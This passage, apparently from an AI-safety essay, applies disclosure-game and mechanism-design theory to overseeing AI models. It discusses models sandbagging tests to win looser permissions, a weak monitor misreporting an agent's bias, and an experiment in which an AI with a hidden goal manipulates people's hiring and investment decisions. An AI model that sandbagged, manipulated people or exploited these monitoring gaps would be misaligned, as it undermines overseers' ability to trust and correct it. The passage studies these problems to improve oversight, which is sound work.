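| The model proves that the code is secure or that it is fast | 2 | 25% |
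| The model names two qualities, and the overseer confirms one of them, chosen at random | 1.5 | 18.75% |

Under the random rule, code with two or three good qualities is always accepted. If the code has only one, the model names that quality and one it lacks, and the code is accepted half the time. Three of the eight cases are like this, so the expected number of errors is 1.5.

No other rule based on a single check can do better. Take code that is secure and fast but undocumented, which the overseer should accept. A model whose code is only secure, or only fast, can make the same claims. The overseer wrongly accepts the code that is only secure if it checks security, and the code that is only fast if it checks speed. If it rejects the claim outright, it wrongly rejects the good code. The error probabilities for these three cases therefore add up to at least 1. There are three such groups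 of cases, and each case with one good quality belongs to two of them, so the total across all the cases is at least 1.5.

The overseer in this example doesn't need to work out how the model chose its claims, because the rule already accounts for the model choosing the most favourable ones. But somebody must list the relevant qualities, and the overseer must be able to check any one of them.

Random checking is not always the best rule. Suppose that two scores are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the overseer should accept the work if they add up to at least 1. Half of all work is unacceptable, and it would pass a random check half the time, so the error rate is 25%. Requiring the model to prove that one score is at least two thirds reduces this to 17%. Sometimes checking one fact doesn't help at all. If the work is acceptable only when two values match, and each can take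 three values, Glazer and Rubinstein show that the overseer can do no better than reject everything.

In the theory, a speaker who makes a false claim risks only rejection. Training could add a further penalty. If acceptance is worth 1 to a model and the penalty for a caught false claim is greater than 1, a model with only one good quality does better to admit that than to claim more and hope the check misses it. The checks must be reliable, or the penalty will fall on honest models too.

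*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested a similar game with 192 students. A sender received two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and made a claim about each. The receiver saw one card and was supposed to accept only if the two cards added up to at least 11. Receivers were right 78% of the time when they chose which card to see and 77% when the sender chose, which was not a significant difference.

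The receivers would have done better to follow a simple rule: check the card with the higher claim, then accept only if the claims add up to at least 11 and the checked card is both as claimed and at least 7. Against the same senders, this rule would have been right 85% of the time, compared with 79% for checking a random card and accepting whenever it was as claimed and the claims added up to at least 11. Senders might have adapted to the first rule, but even if they had exploited it perfectly, it would have given the right answer for 66 of the 81 possible hands, or 81%.

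### Binding the overseer to a rule

These students could have gained from a rule because their own judgement was imperfect. A perfect reasoner gains from committing to a rule only in some situations. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) identifies a broad class of cases in which commitment adds nothing.

In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor as close as possible to the professor's market value. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Those with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean can't tell them apart from those with none. Together, these two groups are worth 50 on average, so the dean pays them 50.

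The dean cannot do better by committing to salaries in advance than by setting them after seeing the evidence. To get professors with bad evidence to show it, the dean would have to pay them more than silent professors. But they are worth less than professors with no evidence, so at least one group's salary would not match its worth.

As in Dye's model, scepticism penalises honest people who have nothing to show: a professor with no evidence is worth 60 and gets 50.

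| Salary for silence | Assumption behind it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Silent professors have no evidence | 225 |
| 50 | Silent professors are a mixture | 150 |
| 30 | Silent professors are hiding bad evidence | 450 |

Some scepticism reduces the dean's error, but treating every silence as a sign of guilt triples it. An overseer who assumes the worst whenever a model reports no security test would make the same mistake if many honest models couldn't run one.

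The theorem by Hart and colleagues assumes that the sender always wants a higher reward and can reveal all or only part of the evidence, and that the receiver wants the reward to match the sender's true value. It also assumes that the sender slightly prefers to tell the whole truth when doing so does not change the reward.

Commitment can help when what the sender wants depends on what the sender is hiding. Suppose half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad evidence, are worth 30 and want a salary as close as possible to 50. Without commitment, everyone stays silent and gets 45. A dean who promised 30 for bad evidence and 71 for silence would get the evidence, because 30 is closer to 50 than 71 is. The average squared error would fall from 225 to about 60. But the dean has to keep the promise, since paying silent professors their true value of 60 would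 lead those with bad evidence to stay silent again. A model that wants to score just below a limit on deployment has this kind of preference.

This is consistent with Kamenica and Gentzkow, whose prosecutor gains a great deal from commitment. The prosecutor is the sender and commits to a way of producing evidence, while in an evidence game the evidence already exists and the receiver commits to a way of responding to it. The judge could gain by requiring a 0.9 probability of guilt because the prosecutor had not yet chosen an investigation and the stricter rule led to a better investigation, whereas the dean's rule cannot change what evidence professors have.

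Glazer and Rubinstein also found that, for random checks of two facts, the best rule needs no commitment, because in one equilibrium the listener would want to follow it anyway. However, Burdea and colleagues point out that their game has many other equilibria, some worse for the listener. Announcing a rule could help both sides settle on the better one. It also lets the overseer follow a policy, such as paying 50 for silence, without having to derive it. Whoever writes the rule must still know how many senders really have no evidence.

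### Rewards that leave nothing to hide

A developer could also design rewards so that a model has nothing to gain from concealment. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a theory of such rewards. In this theory, the designer does not know an AI agent's preferences, abilities or information, but announces in advance how the agent's rewards or permissions will depend on its report about itself and its later actions. The report can be a set of test scores, a track record or an answer in an interview. The UK AI Security Institute lists the project among its grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

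The central assumption is that an agent can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging, but cannot pass a test that requires a capability it lacks. Capabilities therefore work like verifiable evidence.

From this, Bergemann and colleagues derive a revelation principle. For any scheme of tests, messages and rewards in which every agent responds in the way that is best for itself, there is another scheme that leads to the same actions and gives every agent reason to report its preferences and abilities truthfully and to follow an instruction it can carry out. The designer builds the second scheme by giving each honest agent the treatment it would have obtained by gaming the first. An agent that would have sandbagged to get looser permissions now gets them for telling the truth.

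The principle narrows the designer's search to schemes in which an agent does best by being honest and obedient. These schemes must also deter the agent from combining deviations, such as feigning weakness in testing and then misusing the permissions it receives. To get honesty, the designer may still have to give a strong agent as much freedom as it could have got by acting weak.

Suppose a developer would ideally let a weaker agent spend up to $900 and a stronger, less trustworthy one up to $700. The stronger agent can deliberately fail some tests to get the $900 limit, so spending limits work only if they never fall as test scores rise. In their sandbagging example, Bergemann and colleagues show that test-based limits do no better than one limit for everyone if more capable agents are always more biased, but do as well as limits set with knowledge of each agent's abilities and bias if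 more capable agents are less biased.

### A weak monitor for a strong agent

Their example of scalable oversight has a strong agent and a weak monitor. The right action is a number from 0 to 1, and only the agent learns what it is. The agent prefers an action that is higher by some amount, called its bias. The monitor has its own bias and can detect the agent's, perhaps by reading the agent's reasoning. The human's loss is the average squared error of the action. Always choosing 0.5 without consulting the agent would give a loss of 0.083.

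The table gives the human's loss for a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

| What the monitor can do | Loss if the agent's bias is 0.3 | Loss if the agent is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act, or impose 0.5 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit the range of actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set the agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with more power can correct a biased agent more precisely, but it corrects the agent toward the monitor's own preference. With these numbers, simple approval is best if the agent has less than a 9% chance of being biased, and control over rewards is best if the chance is above 12%. In between, letting the monitor set limits is best.

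The human can do better still by restricting which rewards the monitor may choose. Each reward on the menu is meant for an agent with a particular level of bias and cancels exactly that much. But a monitor with a bias of 0.1, watching an agent with a bias of 0.3, has an incentive to report 0.2, because the agent would then overshoot by 0.1, which matches the monitor's own bias.

To prevent this, Bergemann and colleagues add a reward for two absurd actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, set so that the agent would choose one only if the monitor has misreported the agent's bias. If the monitor reports 0.2, the agent chooses 1.8 whenever the right action is above 0.9. This would raise the monitor's loss from 0.01 to 0.056, so the monitor reports the true bias, 0.3. The agent then takes the right action, and the human's loss is zero.

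However, an honest mistake would have the same effect as a lie. If the monitor misread a bias of 0.3 as 0.2, the human's loss would be 0.081, almost as high as without the agent. Real developers would also hesitate to attach a reward to a disastrous action.

To use this scheme, the designer must know:

- exactly what the agent did, though not what the right action was;
- which biases the agent might have, and how they affect its choices;
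- that the monitor can detect the agent's bias accurately;
- an upper limit on the monitor's bias, though not its size or direction;
- that the agent and the monitor both respond to rewards as the theory assumes.

Test-based limits also require the designer to know which agents can imitate which others and how bias varies with capability. Other schemes in the paper use several agents. One rewards each agent for how well its report predicts the others' reports, which requires the designer to know what each type of agent believes about the others. Another bases two agents' rewards on the difference between their actions, and works when their biases are in opposite directions and the relationship between those biases is known.

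With these rewards, the overseer doesn't have to work out what an agent's silence means, but the designer does. The same is true of correcting RLHF for raters' beliefs. Confession training is a practical attempt at a similar incentive. Bergemann and colleagues offer only theory so far, and its first condition is a serious obstacle when an agent controls which of its actions the designer sees, because no reward can depend on the hidden ones.

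### Advisers that warn the overseer

Another approach helps the overseer without changing the model's incentives. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a "warden", an AI adviser that reads a conversation between a person and another AI system. The warden can send the person private warnings, but it cannot block messages or see the other system's reasoning.

In their experiment, 120 people each made decisions in four scenarios. In two, the AI system had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker of two candidates. It achieved its goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, even though the warden was the weaker AI model. The reduction ranged from 45 percentage points for an investment decision to 19 points for hiring, though the hiring reduction could be due to chance. In simulations with AI models in place of people, wardens reduced the manipulating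 model's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. Even wardens much weaker than that model reduced it by an average of 21.2 points.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI system had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the choice. If all wrong decisions are equally harmful, these figures imply that a warden is worth having only when more than about 20% of AI systems are manipulative. If giving in to manipulation is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the threshold falls to about 2%.

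A warden can remind people that the sender may have a purpose, which helps with the second requirement, knowing how the sender chose the evidence. It helps less with the third, because it has access only to the conversation, not to a list of the tests that an agent ran but did not mention. Wachowiak and colleagues did not separate selective presentation from lies and pressure, so their figures do not show how well a warden detects omissions.

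The warden itself needs oversight, because the absence of a warning is as hard to interpret as a critic's clean review. Participants trusted it fairly highly despite its false alarms, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 5. Developers can plant known manipulations and measure how many it catches, as they do with auditors. This is easier than testing the stronger system directly, because the warden has a narrower job. But the manipulative system in the experiment was not trying to evade a warden, and the warden had no reason to help it. If both came from the same training, they might share blind spots or goals.

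### Selecting evidence for a reader who takes it at face value

A trusted program could also choose what the overseer reads. Guo and Spiess compare a sophisticated reader of such a selection, who uses selection-aware updating, with a naive reader, who uses face-value updating.

A rule for selecting facts that is ideal for sophisticated readers can be useless to naive ones. For example, a program could show the date of a code file when the code is sound and its length when the code is flawed. A sophisticated reader, who knows the rule, can tell whether the code is sound from which fact appears, while a naive reader learns nothing. Guo and Spiess prove that the best rule for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily worse for naive readers than the rule that is best for them. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers can also take an impractical amount of computation. If the number of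 facts shown has a fixed limit, a program can find the best rule for naive readers in reasonable time. Sophisticated readers do at least as well with that rule as naive readers do.

In the code example, a program designed for a naive overseer would choose the items that bring the overseer's answer closest to the one they would give after seeing the full record. Suppose the program can show at most three of the ten checks. If eight passed, the full record gives 0.82, and showing three passes gives 0.85. If six passed, the full record gives 0.05, and showing two failures gives 0.04. Showing three passes is fair in the first case but would be badly misleading in the second.

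A naive reader can do worse with more information. In the housing data, a simulated reader did better with ten well-chosen facts than with all 43 facts other than the price, because its assumptions about how the facts relate were imperfect.

These results assume that the program's objective matches the reader's. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a program with a different objective could deceive the reader by leaving out the most relevant facts. The program also needs the full record and an accurate model of how the reader will interpret it. Developers could check whether readers reach the same conclusions from a sample of the program's selections as from the full records.

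### When evidence is safe at face value

Some evidence is strong enough that the overseer does not need to think about why the model showed it. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, work out when this is true for a court. A litigant has private knowledge of the case and may also have a document. A court that sees the document can learn from its existence, which is more likely if the claim is true, and from the litigant's decision to show it, which may reveal some of that private knowledge.

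A jury can safely take a favourable document at face value if the evidence in it outweighs anything the jury could infer from the litigant's decision to show it. Even a jury that suspected that only litigants with bad cases show such a document would become more favourable on seeing it. Every litigant who has the document therefore shows it, and the jury learns nothing more from the decision to do so.

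Suppose a model can submit the result of one check that the overseer specified. With the pass rates from the code example, a pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the code is sound. The model also has private doubts about 80% of flawed code and 20% of sound code, so doubts are four times as likely if the code is flawed. Because 4 is more than 1.8, the pass is not safe. An overseer who believed that only models with doubts submit a pass would lower the probability that the code is sound from 0.5 to 0.31. Models with sound code might then withhold a pass to avoid this reaction.

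If the overseer specifies three checks and accepts only a report that all three passed, the ratio is 0.729 ÷ 0.125 = 5.8. This is more than 4, so the report is safe to take at face value. If the model could instead pick any three passes from ten checks, the ratio would drop to 1.06 and the report would no longer be safe to take at face value.

Forced disclosure can also make evidence safe. In the example with one check, it would be enough for a separate system to send the overseer the result in at least 36% of the cases where the code passed, regardless of whether the model would have disclosed it, provided the overseer could not tell which of the two had sent it.

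When the condition fails, the two sides can misread each other even if both are rational, and the harm can exceed the benefit the evidence would have brought if taken at face value. Bull and Watson argue that a court worried about this worst case should sometimes exclude relevant evidence. They also show that a court may need to admit several documents together or not at all. An overseer could likewise refuse individual test results and accept only a complete, specified set. The required set would have to grow as models learned more about the flaws in their own work, because it takes stronger evidence to outweigh stronger private knowledge.
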